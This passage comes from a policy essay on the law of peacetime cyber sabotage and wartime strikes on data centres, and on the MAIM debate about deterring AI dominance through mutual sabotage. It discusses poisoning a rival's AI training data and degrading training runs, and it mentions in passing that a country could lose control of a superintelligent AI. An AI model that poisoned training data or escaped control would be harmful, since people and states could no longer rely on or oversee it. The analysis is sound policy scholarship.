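UN negotiators have partly avoided the problem by agreeing on non-binding norms. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) notes that under these norms, in place since 2015, states should not damage critical infrastructure that serves the public.

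### An argument for legal sabotage

Corn and Jensen ask whether the United States could lawfully corrupt the data that China uses to develop AI. They argue that China's AI research is very unlikely to be an armed attack or a use of force against the United States, so the United States could not claim self-defence. In most cases the research is not illegal intervention either, so the United States could not justify sabotage as a response to an unlawful act by China. The operation would have to be lawful without either justification.

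They think such sabotage could be lawful. Data poisoning is unlikely to count as force. It amounts to intervention only if the saboteur means to dictate China's actions or take away a choice that belongs to China, which depends on the case. No rule forbids cyber sabotage as such, just as none forbids espionage. They conclude that a carefully designed operation "would not otherwise be barred by international law", though they do not recommend one.

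The last step is the hardest because the post does not address sovereignty as a separate rule. This omission does not affect the argument on the British view, but on the French or African Union view the argument fails for any operation that changes data inside a Chinese network. A saboteur might avoid a break-in by planting poisoned pages on websites elsewhere and waiting for a Chinese developer to copy them. France would still take the effects into account.

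The comparison with espionage is also weak, since a spy copies data and leaves the owner's version intact. Corn and Jensen point out that states have often carried out sabotage in peacetime, as when Germany bombed a munitions depot in New York harbour in 1916. But a custom becomes law only if states believe they are acting legally, and governments that hide and deny their sabotage show little sign of believing this.

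Corn and Jensen's point about coercion is stronger. A victim who does not know about an operation can hardly feel pressure to change its policy. A lawyer could reply that secretly wrecking a national programme removes the choice altogether, which the post accepts may be coercion. At most, then, Corn and Jensen show that the legality of such sabotage is disputed. If it is legal, it is also legal for China to poison American developers' data.

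### What a victim may do in reply

A victim state can always protest. It can also take unfriendly steps that would be legal even without provocation, such as expelling diplomats or imposing most types of sanctions. International law does not require proof before a state takes these steps, so a government that blames the wrong state may damage a relationship without breaking the law. This is one reason the United States and China can respond to each other's export controls so quickly.

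*Countermeasures* are acts that would normally be illegal but the law excuses because the target state broke the law first. The victim of a sabotaged training run might, for example, disable the servers that the attackers used. Under articles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a countermeasure must aim to make the offender stop or repair the harm. It must also be proportionate, reversible where possible and free of force. The victim should normally first ask the offender to stop, though Britain and some others do not think a warning is always necessary. Estonia says allies may join in, but France has said they may not.

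A state breaks the law if it takes countermeasures against the wrong country or in response to a lawful act. Britain's narrow view of sovereignty therefore gives its own hackers more freedom but leaves Britain with fewer lawful responses when someone quietly degrades a British system.

Self-defence requires an armed attack and good evidence, and any force used in response must be necessary and proportionate. In 2003 the International Court of Justice rejected an American claim of self-defence for destroying Iranian oil platforms, partly because the United States had not proved that Iran was behind the missile and mine attacks it was responding to. Self-defence is harder to justify against secret sabotage, which may be discovered only after it has ended, because the purpose of self-defence is to stop an attack, not to punish one. For example, whoever ran the simulations that fast16 corrupted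 would have no attack left to stop twenty years later.

Investigators have to show who carried out an operation and that those people acted for a state. A government is responsible for its own agencies and for private hackers who follow its instructions or work under its direction or control, but not for patriotic hackers who merely share its aims. A Taiwanese court could jail the captain of the Hong Tai 58 for cutting a cable without showing that he acted for China, but its verdict would not justify countermeasures against China.

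### When a data centre becomes a military target

Humanitarian law binds both sides in a war, whoever started it. Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out the main targeting rules, but the customary versions of those rules bind them, as Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains.

An object is a *military objective* only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or disabling it would give the attacker a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. All other objects are civilian, and attacking them is unlawful.

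Whether a data centre is a lawful target usually depends on how it is being used now or will be used soon. Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt say in Just Security that the particular building has to serve the army, so a contract between Amazon and an army is not enough. Storing military intelligence or running military AI would count, but holding personnel files on park rangers would not.

What a data centre was used for in the past does not make it a lawful target either. The Intercept (2026) asked whether the New Carlisle data centre is the equivalent of a bomb factory, since Anthropic trained Claude partly there and American forces reportedly used Claude against Iran. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, answered that it depends on how the site is being used at the time of the attack. If engineers were still using it to fine-tune the model for military operations,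 it could be a lawful target.

Klonowska and Schmitt consider the contribution test fairly easy to pass and put more weight on the advantage. They think destroying one of several copies of an army's data still brings a small but definite advantage. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute UNIDIR, likewise holds that backups should not affect whether the advantage exists.

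The United States also considers it lawful to attack objects that sustain a war economically, such as oil exports that pay for it. Most other states reject this. A country might try to use the American view to justify bombing a cloud company for the revenue it brings the enemy.

The prevailing view is that an attacker in doubt about whether a building is civilian must treat it as civilian. Iranian state television reportedly said that the Gulf strikes were meant "to identify" the role of Amazon's sites in supporting enemy forces. Striking for that purpose would be illegal, because an attacker must establish a site's role before it fires. But The Intercept reports that Iran wanted to "highlight" the sites' role, so the problem may partly be the translation.

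### One building, an army and a bank

Suppose a data centre has ten halls. An army uses one to run an AI system that finds targets in drone footage, and banks use the other nine to process payments.

The Lieber Institute's *Dual-Use Objects and Dual-Purpose Attacks* (2026) notes that "dual-use" is not a recognised category in the law of armed conflict. On the prevailing view, the army's hall makes the whole building a military objective, as long as losing it would hinder the army. Even then, the rule of *proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage, and the rule of *precautions* requires the attacker to do everything feasible to reduce that harm.

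States disagree about which harm to count. The United States and Israel do not count harm to the civilian parts of a military objective if an attacker cannot hit those parts separately, whereas the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) does.

| Expected harm | American and Israeli view | ICRC view |
|---|---|---|
| Technicians die | Counts | Counts |
| Neighbouring homes burn | Counts | Counts |
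| The banks' servers burn | Does not count | Counts |
| The banks' records disappear | Does not count | Should count, though the law is unsettled |
| Customers cannot pay for a day | Mere inconvenience | Mere inconvenience |
| A clinic's systems fail and patients die | Counts if foreseeable | Counts if foreseeable |

According to Klonowska and Schmitt, disruption to banking would count against the lawfulness of an attack only if it led to physical harm such as severe hunger. Lawyers have not settled whether other losses of function ever count. An attacker could therefore deprive the public of its payment system for weeks and might still meet the legal standard.

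An attacker can foresee some of this harm but not all of it. A fire at an OVHcloud data centre in Strasbourg in 2021 took 3.6 million web pages offline, according to Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026), so widespread outages are foreseeable. An outsider would find it much harder to know that a particular clinic depends on a particular data centre.

Precautions might include warning the staff, if circumstances allow, or hitting only the army's hall. A cyber operation that cut off the army's access might achieve the same result without a fire. On the ICRC view, the attacker would have to choose such an option, if feasible, to spare the banks' servers, while on the American and Israeli view it would have to do so only to protect people and other property.

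### Were the strikes of 2026 legal?

Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute told Euronews (2026) that the Amazon site was very likely purely civilian and therefore unlawful to attack. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) is more cautious, saying there is a serious case for treating a data centre as a target if it actually supports military intelligence, planning or AI targeting.

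Klonowska and Schmitt do not say whether the strikes on the Gulf sites were lawful, because nobody has published what the sites were running. American rules normally require cloud contractors to keep military data inside the United States or on military premises, which makes it less likely that the sites held classified files. They could still have run AI for nearby forces, since running it farther away would slow its responses. If the sites had no military role and were not almost certain to gain one, the strikes were illegal.

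Boulanin's view seems more likely to be right on the public record, especially because the law presumes that a building is civilian when its status is in doubt. Iran may have had intelligence that outsiders have not seen. But its July attack on Bahrain is harder to defend, because Amazon's cloud region there had been offline since April. Destroying machines that are already out of service gives little military advantage unless the enemy is about to restart them.

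Joseph Jarnecki of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, thinks Ukraine's strikes against Yandex probably broke humanitarian law, according to Fakti.bg's *Data Center Strikes*, a translation of a Politico article. Kubo Mačák, an expert on the subject, did not give a verdict on the strikes. He said there might be grounds for attacking a data centre that stores military intelligence or runs military AI, but that hosting bot farms to meddle in foreign elections would not be enough.

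Volodymyr Zelensky said the strikes had made social networks less toxic. Even if that were true, it would not make Yandex's buildings military objectives. Revenge would not make them military objectives either. A senior official familiar with the operation told Politico that the Ukrainians wanted to show that both sides could play this game, but Russia and Ukraine have both joined Additional Protocol I, which forbids reprisals against civilian objects. Ukraine's better argument is that the strikes were meant to disrupt military planning and communications.

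It would have to make that argument separately for each site. The Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* makes this point about Ukraine's strikes on warehouses belonging to Wildberries, a Russian online retailer. A shared owner does not turn several buildings into one target. If Yandex ran military software at its Vladimir site, that would not justify attacking its site in Kaluga. The same test applies to Russia's claim that Ukrainian data centres support Ukraine's armed forces.

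### Is data an object?

The targeting rules were written with bombs and buildings in mind, and they protect civilian "objects" against "attacks". *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations* (Biggio and Kastelic, 2026) compares how governments apply both words to hacking.

| Question | Yes | No | Undecided or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can disabling a system be an attack without physical damage? | 12 | 6 | 6 |
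| Is data an object? | 7 | 2 | 2 |

Some of these positions are qualified, and most governments have not taken one. Israel answers no to both questions. It says that an attack must be likely to cause death, injury or physical damage, so cutting the power to an airfield would qualify if aircraft were likely to crash. France says that an operation can be an attack if it stops a system from providing its service, even temporarily. Israel and Denmark hold that data is not an object because nobody can see or touch it. The ICRC replies that this would leave essential civilian data, such as bank accounts and medical files, without the protection that civilian objects receive.

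Biggio and Kastelic imagine malware that reaches two data centres, one military and one civilian, through the power grid that supplies them. If the malware is likely to start fires, it is an attack under any definition. If it only deletes data, it is not an attack on the narrow reading, so the attacker is not bound by the full rules on proportionality and precautions and has mainly a general duty to take constant care to spare civilians. On the broad reading, all the rules apply, and malware that spreads indiscriminately through civilian and military files would be illegal.

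Treating data as an object also makes military data a lawful target. The weights of an army's targeting model, for example, could then be a military objective in their own right. An attacker able to delete the weights might have to do so instead of bombing the building that houses them, if deletion brought a similar advantage with less danger to civilians.

### When a cloud company hosts military work

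Private ownership does not protect a company's data centres, nor does having mostly civilian customers. Hickey and colleagues, lawyers at Mayer Brown, warn that cloud companies often separate military from civilian work only by software. Both kinds of work run on the same machines, so an enemy can argue that the hardware is contributing to the war.

Governments must also take feasible steps to protect their own civilians from the effects of attacks, which may mean keeping military work off the systems that banks and hospitals use. South Korea built a separate defence data centre. When North Korean hackers attacked it in 2017, civilian services were unaffected, according to Just Security. Amazon sells the Pentagon self-contained modular data centres that can also keep military work separate. Israel, however, argues that government data centres alone cannot match the computing power of the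 big cloud companies.

Hickey and colleagues advise companies to label or separate military work where they can, and to tell potential enemies which sites are civilian. Separation protects ordinary customers but gives the enemy a clearer target. Publishing a list of civilian sites also suggests that unlisted sites are military. The ICRC is developing a digital emblem, an electronic version of the red cross, for hospitals and humanitarian organisations, but it is not designed for a building that also serves an army.

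Employees are civilians, and an enemy may target them only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under the ICRC's test, an act counts as direct participation if it is likely to cause military harm or hurt protected people, causes that harm directly, and is meant to help one side against the other. A technician replacing a fan probably would not meet the requirement of direct cause, but could still die in a lawful strike on the building. An engineer refining a model that an army is using to pick targets is at greater risk of becoming a lawful target, though lawyers disagree about where the line falls.

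Hosting military work abroad can draw countries that are not fighting into a conflict. Israel's signals intelligence unit reportedly kept intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands until Microsoft cut off its access in 2025. An enemy of Israel that bombed those servers would also have used force against the Netherlands, and would have needed a justification for that under the UN Charter even if the building had passed both tests for a military objective.

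## Would the threat of mutual sabotage restrain rivals?

Lawyers disagree about the legality of much peacetime sabotage, so the law may do little to stop a government that fears a rival's AI. In March 2025, three Americans argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that this fear could help keep the peace. They were Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, reasoning that no country will bid for AI dominance if every country expects its rivals to sabotage the attempt.

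### The argument for MAIM

The paper is about *superintelligence*, meaning AI that is far better than people at nearly every intellectual task. Six months later, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restated the reasoning and answered its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

They start from the claim that superintelligence could let one country dominate all the others. A country with a vast number of AI scientists could invent weapons faster than its rivals could respond, and might even be able to disarm their nuclear forces. The most likely route is an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems do all the research needed to build better ones. A lead of a few months might then grow until nobody could catch up. The leading country might also lose control of its AI, which would threaten its allies as well as its enemies.

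Rivals would probably detect an American attempt to build superintelligence before it succeeded. Intelligence agencies need little reason to spy on foreign AI developers, and Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections a recursion, in which AI systems develop better AI, takes months or years to produce superintelligence. Russia, for example, would not stake its survival on an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully.

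The rivals could also act, because AI projects are currently easier to sabotage than to defend. Training a frontier model takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. Most developers have poor security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips. Defending against these threats would take time and money that a developer needs to stay competitive.

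If these premises hold, a government has to assume that its rivals would stop a bid for dominance before it succeeded. It therefore has little reason to attempt one, and the threat of sabotage deters it without any attack taking place.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang arrange the possible responses in order of severity. States begin with espionage and covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run. They can then escalate to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the milder responses gives the rival a chance to back down.

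The paper also proposes measures to keep sabotage from escalating. Governments should tell one another in advance what they would attack and how. They should build AI data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and let rivals check what the data centres are doing, so that nobody attacks a harmless project.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complain that the paper fails to distinguish clearly between predicting mutual sabotage and recommending it. The difference matters because states might sabotage one another's AI whether or not anyone thinks it wise. Their article, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), deals only with the prediction.

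### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM echoes Mutual Assured Destruction, or MAD, the idea that nuclear powers do not attack each other because the victim would destroy the attacker in return. That is *deterrence by punishment*. MAIM mainly relies on *deterrence by denial*, which means convincing a rival that its plan will fail. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons.

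The comparison with Iran is not very encouraging. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas China and Russia have many. Efforts against Iran also had to continue, since the United States reportedly struck another nuclear facility there in July 2026.

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence work and ask whether MAIM meets them.

| Condition | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
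|---|---|---|
| A clear red line | A launch is unmistakable | AI progress is gradual |
| Visibility | A victim can see missiles coming | Projects may be hidden or hard to judge |
| Attribution | The victim knows who fired | AI-enabled attacks may be untraceable |
| Retaliatory forces survive a first strike | Very likely | Unclear |
| The response succeeds | Very likely | Uncertain |
| Owners keep control of the weapon | Very likely | Control over advanced AI could be lost |
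| Both sides understand the rules | Yes | Not yet |

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM needs neither attribution nor forces that survive a first strike. A state sabotages a rival's AI before the rival can use it, so the state does not have to absorb an attack first. A developer who expects sabotage also has reason to hold back, even without knowing who the saboteur would be.

They are right about surviving a first strike. Their answer on attribution is weaker, because they also say that early attacks can serve as a warning that a rival has crossed a line. That warning works only if the rival knows who attacked and why. If a training run simply goes wrong, as the simulations targeted by fast16 did, the developer may not realise that anyone objected.

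Michael Mazarr, a researcher at RAND, raises a more basic objection in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that the Cold War never became a direct war because neither side could gain by striking first. MAIM requires both sides to stay ready to strike first, which he considers the reverse of what made MAD stable. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two systems differ, but say MAIM only has to hold for some years, until states can reach an agreement they can verify.

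### Would superintelligence bring dominance?

Sabotaging a rival's AI makes sense only if there is something to fear from the rival's lead. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that advanced AI would free any country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that a country could never properly test a plan to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once. The rival could also use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its command systems off outside networks. If Fearon is right, a nuclear power that fell behind in AI might become poorer and weaker but would still be too dangerous to invade.

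Wildeford and Delaney add that the AI gap between countries may stay small. They estimate that China was about six months behind the United States in 2025, and say it could close part of any gap by stealing model weights. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a six-month lead could become an enormous advantage once AI does the research. Nobody has yet seen AI fully take over AI research, so this dispute remains open.

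But a government will act on what it believes, even if that belief is wrong, as Karl Mueller argues in the same collection as Fearon. A leader who wrongly thinks a rival is about to neutralise their country's nuclear forces has the same reason to attack as one who is right.

### Can rivals tell how far a project has got?

Satellite images can show a data centre but not what the AI model inside it can do. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Jason Ross Arnold warns that a government might therefore miss the signs of a breakthrough until it was too late, or mistake ordinary work for a threat and sabotage it.

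Foreign spies have to judge a rival's AI progress from a distance, and even the developers find it hard to judge. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that favours halting the development of superintelligence, points out that developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at a particular task. A finished model can also become much more capable when engineers give it further training or better tools.

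Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hoped that the threat of sabotage would persuade rivals to accept inspections. Abecassis considers this circular. To threaten an attack for crossing a line, a state must be able to tell when its rival has crossed it, and that requires the inspections. The state could instead threaten something unrelated to AI, but that would look like blackmail.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They expect states to start with spying and add inspections later, since no government will open its data centres without a strong reason. This partly answers the circularity problem, because spies do learn something. But states would make the most mistakes early on, when they have to rely on spies alone.

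Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the RAND collection, thinks this period of uncertainty is the main danger and that a faster, more open race might shorten it. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the next chapter that speed makes developers cut corners on safety and security. A hurried developer is also unlikely to welcome foreign inspectors.

### Where is the red line?

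The clearest red line that MAIM's supporters offer is an intelligence recursion. Hendrycks gives the example of thousands of AI systems doing AI research with no people involved. MIRI says it might be too late to respond by then, because some people expect a recursion to move too quickly for a rival to identify it and react.

A developer could also approach the line in small steps, a tactic strategists call *salami slicing*. Suppose AI does 30 percent of a company's research this year, 50 percent next year and 70 percent the year after. No single step looks like a reason to attack, and by the time the figure reaches 100 percent the company may already be far ahead.

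Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion would be slow enough to disrupt, and that a red line need not be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid.

That example supports them less than they suggest. A national blackout would be obvious, so the only doubt is how the United States would respond. With AI research, it would also be unclear whether anything had happened that called for a response. The vague threat also hasn't kept hackers out of American utilities. Volt Typhoon stayed in some networks for years, which is a kind of salami slicing too.

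Abecassis would move the line much earlier, to the point when advanced chips are made or gathered in large numbers in data centres. Factories and large data centres are easier to find than a new algorithm. But such an early line would catch many harmless projects, and he accepts that it would delay some of AI's benefits.

### Hiding a project, or starting again

Wildeford and Delaney think a country that expected sabotage might put its project beyond a rival's reach by spreading training across many sites or building underground. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier sites are currently huge and easy to find, and that moving or burying them would be very expensive for the developer. This is broadly true in 2026, but dispersal will become cheaper if companies learn to train models across distant sites.

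Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) of RAND replied in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, published the same month as the original paper. According to Mazarr's later summary, they argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. An attacker could do a lot of damage by hitting only the largest sites, but the smaller ones could keep working.

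Even a successful attack might only cause a delay. If a training run goes wrong, the developer can return to an earlier checkpoint. MIRI's essay cites an estimate that Stuxnet affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop exercises about a race to superintelligence, Abecassis has often seen the American and Chinese teams secretly sabotage each other. This slows both sides, but he has yet to see it halt AI development.

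Would a delay be enough to deter anyone? Suppose a government values dominance at 100, its project costs 10, and sabotage has a 50 percent chance of ending the project for good. The expected value of going ahead is

(1 − 0.5) × 100 − 10 = 40

so the government should go ahead. Sabotage would have to succeed more than 90 percent of the time before giving up became the better choice. If sabotage can't be that reliable, the rival has to threaten further harm with an expected cost above 40, such as attacks on other industries or on the armed forces. MAIM then becomes deterrence by punishment, which Abecassis considers far more dangerous.

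Rehman and colleagues argue that a country that gives up its project loses it just as surely as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well try.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. The rival would have to divert money from research to protection, and might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. If it fortified its facilities and refused to negotiate, other states would at least know its intentions. Delay also has some value because it gives countries that are behind a chance to catch up and diplomats time to talk.

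### Could sabotage start a war?

In 2018 the American government declared that it might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a Chinese leader who believed this might accept the risk of American dominance rather than sabotage an American AI project. The threat of retaliation would then deter the sabotage that was supposed to restrain the project.

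Rehman and colleagues worry about what would happen if both sides do take the threat seriously. Each would study the other's laboratories with "an intensity verging on paranoia", which could lead to a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Critics have also called the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it is self-defence, not aggression, because the country seeking total dominance is the one upsetting the balance. Current law gives this argument little support, because AI research is very unlikely to count as an armed attack, as Corn and Jensen acknowledge. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the norms to change as governments come to understand the danger.

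Their main answer is that the danger comes from the race. Russia, with a weak AI industry, might choose outright war if it could neither disrupt its rivals' projects nor steal their models. An agreed ladder would give it a less drastic option. This is a fair point, but a government that has publicly threatened to attack looks weak if it holds back, so the threat could push it into an attack it would otherwise have avoided.

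### The saboteur's calculation

A simple calculation shows how much depends on intelligence. Suppose a government values the loss it would suffer from a rival's dominance at 100, and sabotage would prevent that dominance half the time. If the government thinks the rival has a 20 percent chance of achieving dominance, the sabotage is worth

0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 10

If it thinks the chance is 40 percent, the sabotage is worth 20. Retaliation has an expected cost of 15, so the government should attack in the second case but not in the first. It breaks even at

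15 ÷ (0.5 × 100) = 30%

The government never knows the true chance, only what its analysts tell it.

| True chance of dominance | Analysts' estimate | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | Hold back | Correct |
| 20% | 40% | Attack | False alarm: costs 15 to gain 10 |
| 40% | 20% | Hold back | Missed threat: gives up 20 to save 15 |
| 40% | 40% | Attack | Correct |

False alarms become likelier if the analysts keep looking. Suppose the true chance is 20 percent and the estimates follow a bell curve around it with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. About 16 percent of estimates will then be above 30 percent. If the government reviews the question four times a year, and each review makes its own independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

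1 − 0.84^4 ≈ 50%

With two governments watching each other, it is about 75 percent. Real analysts tend to repeat their earlier judgements, which would make false alarms less frequent but also leave a missed threat undetected for longer.

The expected loss from retaliation is just as uncertain, because no intelligence agency can tell a 1.5 percent chance of war from a 3 percent chance. A figure of 15 could mean a 1.5 percent chance of a war that causes losses of 1,000. If the chance is really 3 percent, the expected loss doubles to 30 and the break-even point rises to 60 percent.

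People seem to reason roughly this way. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise about a race between the United States and China to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most tasks. Participants who thought the winner would gain more gave more serious consideration to responses that could lead to a crisis.

### Should a country leave itself open to attack?

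Strong data-centre security can undermine MAIM. The regime that *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls "Threat of Sabotage" is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and can sabotage it. Strong security makes both harder. For example, the isolation that the SL5 draft requires would make it harder for a rival to confirm that nothing alarming was going on inside the data centre.

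Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise against hardening AI projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate from December 2025, Delaney concludes that someone who prefers MAIM to an American race should oppose SL5. A country that gave up cyber defence might then avoid missile strikes. *Against racing to AGI*, a paper from July 2025, similarly warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain.

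Suppose a government puts a rival's chance of dominance at 25 percent and its own chance of successful sabotage at 50 percent. An attack is worth 12.5, less than the 15 it would cost. The rival then starts building a sealed, heavily guarded site, and the alarmed government raises its estimate of the rival's chance of dominance to 40 percent.

| Chance that sabotage still works | Value of attacking | Attack? |
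|---|---|---|
| 50% (before the new defences take effect) | 0.4 × 0.5 × 100 = 20 | Yes |
| 40% (partly protected) | 0.4 × 0.4 × 100 = 16 | Yes |
| 30% (well protected) | 0.4 × 0.3 × 100 = 12 | No |

In this example, the finished defences keep the peace, but the danger comes while the rival is building them, because the attacker knows it will soon lose its chance to attack.

Other researchers at RAND draw the opposite conclusion from MAIM's supporters. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to withstand an attack, without trying to win the race or slow it down. Mazarr proposes hiding, dispersing and defending AI sites, along with a formal promise by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI. He also wants the United States to invest enough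 in AI to avoid falling far behind.

His plan creates its own problem, because a country that hides its sites makes its promises harder to check. Secure sites that admit inspectors would be less alarming than sites that keep everyone out. The two countries could also treat different systems differently, since moving a secret training cluster into a mountain might threaten others but backing up a bank's records abroad does not.

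Staying vulnerable also carries a risk of theft by third parties. A site that China's intelligence services can easily enter may also be easy for criminals or other governments to enter, and a thief who copies the model weights is not bound by an understanding between Washington and Beijing.

### What models and forecasts add

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) treats the race as a series of games between the United States and China. The first is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players do better if both cooperate, but each has a reason to cheat. The payoffs below are invented to show how such a game works, and the American payoff is listed first.

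| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| United States cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| United States sabotages | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China cooperates, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by sabotaging and 3 by cooperating. If China sabotages, the United States gets 1 by sabotaging and 0 by cooperating. Sabotage is better for the United States either way, and China faces the same choice, so both sabotage and get 1, when they could have had 3 by cooperating.

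Root finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome even though cooperation would produce the most economic growth. This counts against MAIM, which relies on threats that nobody has to carry out. The game is played only once, which makes it a hard test because neither player can respond to what the other does. But Root reports that outcomes get worse when the model adds powerful new weapons, the option of striking first, or repeated play, which often helps rivals cooperate. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes dangers that both countries share, such as losing control of AI or letting it spread to others.

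Delaney takes a different approach and puts a probability on each step. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China will use sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. Together these give

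0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25%

His estimates are personal judgements, and the total changes substantially if they are adjusted. Raising each by ten percentage points gives about 39 percent, and lowering each by the same amount gives 15 percent. His original estimates also imply a 17 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China sabotages American AI effectively and the United States does not back down. In that case, the threat would have failed, and the two countries would be in open conflict over AI or close to it.

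Delaney's first step depends on what Chinese leaders think, which MAIM's main critics know only second-hand. According to Mazarr, most reports agree that Chinese experts don't currently foresee a sudden, severe disadvantage. They expect a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Delaney adds that doubt about whether today's language models will lead to superintelligence seems more common among influential people in China than in the United States. If Chinese leaders share that doubt, they have little reason to threaten the sabotage that is supposed to deter the United States.

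### What can the strikes of 2026 show?

The attacks on data centres in the Gulf, Ukraine and Russia support MAIM's premise that large computing sites are easier to attack than to defend. They also show that governments are willing to attack such sites, which might have seemed far-fetched in 2025.

But the governments that attacked were already at war, so they didn't have to decide whether stopping an AI project was worth starting a war. That is the central question for the United States and China in peacetime. None of the attackers is known to have been trying to prevent a rival from dominating the world through AI.

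The reactions do not closely fit MAIM either. The UAE has continued with its largest AI project. One developer paused its investments in the region, but a company avoiding a war zone is different from a government giving up a bid for dominance. In the other war, Ukraine answered Russia's strikes on data centres with strikes of its own.

Ukraine hit data centres inside Russia, a nuclear power, without provoking a nuclear response. This is slight evidence against the fear that any physical strike would lead to nuclear war. But by then the two countries had been fighting for more than four years, and Russia had absorbed many other attacks. A Chinese missile hitting a data centre in Ohio during peacetime would be a much greater shock.

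A record of attacks is also a poor test of deterrence, because when deterrence works there are no attacks to record. If a government has already held back an AI project for fear of sabotage, it would have good reasons to keep that secret.

The strikes are better evidence of what might happen if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan. Delaney expects attacks on AI sites to seem less outlandish in that case, and the wars of 2026 support his view. By then, however, the threat of sabotage would be just one part of the war.
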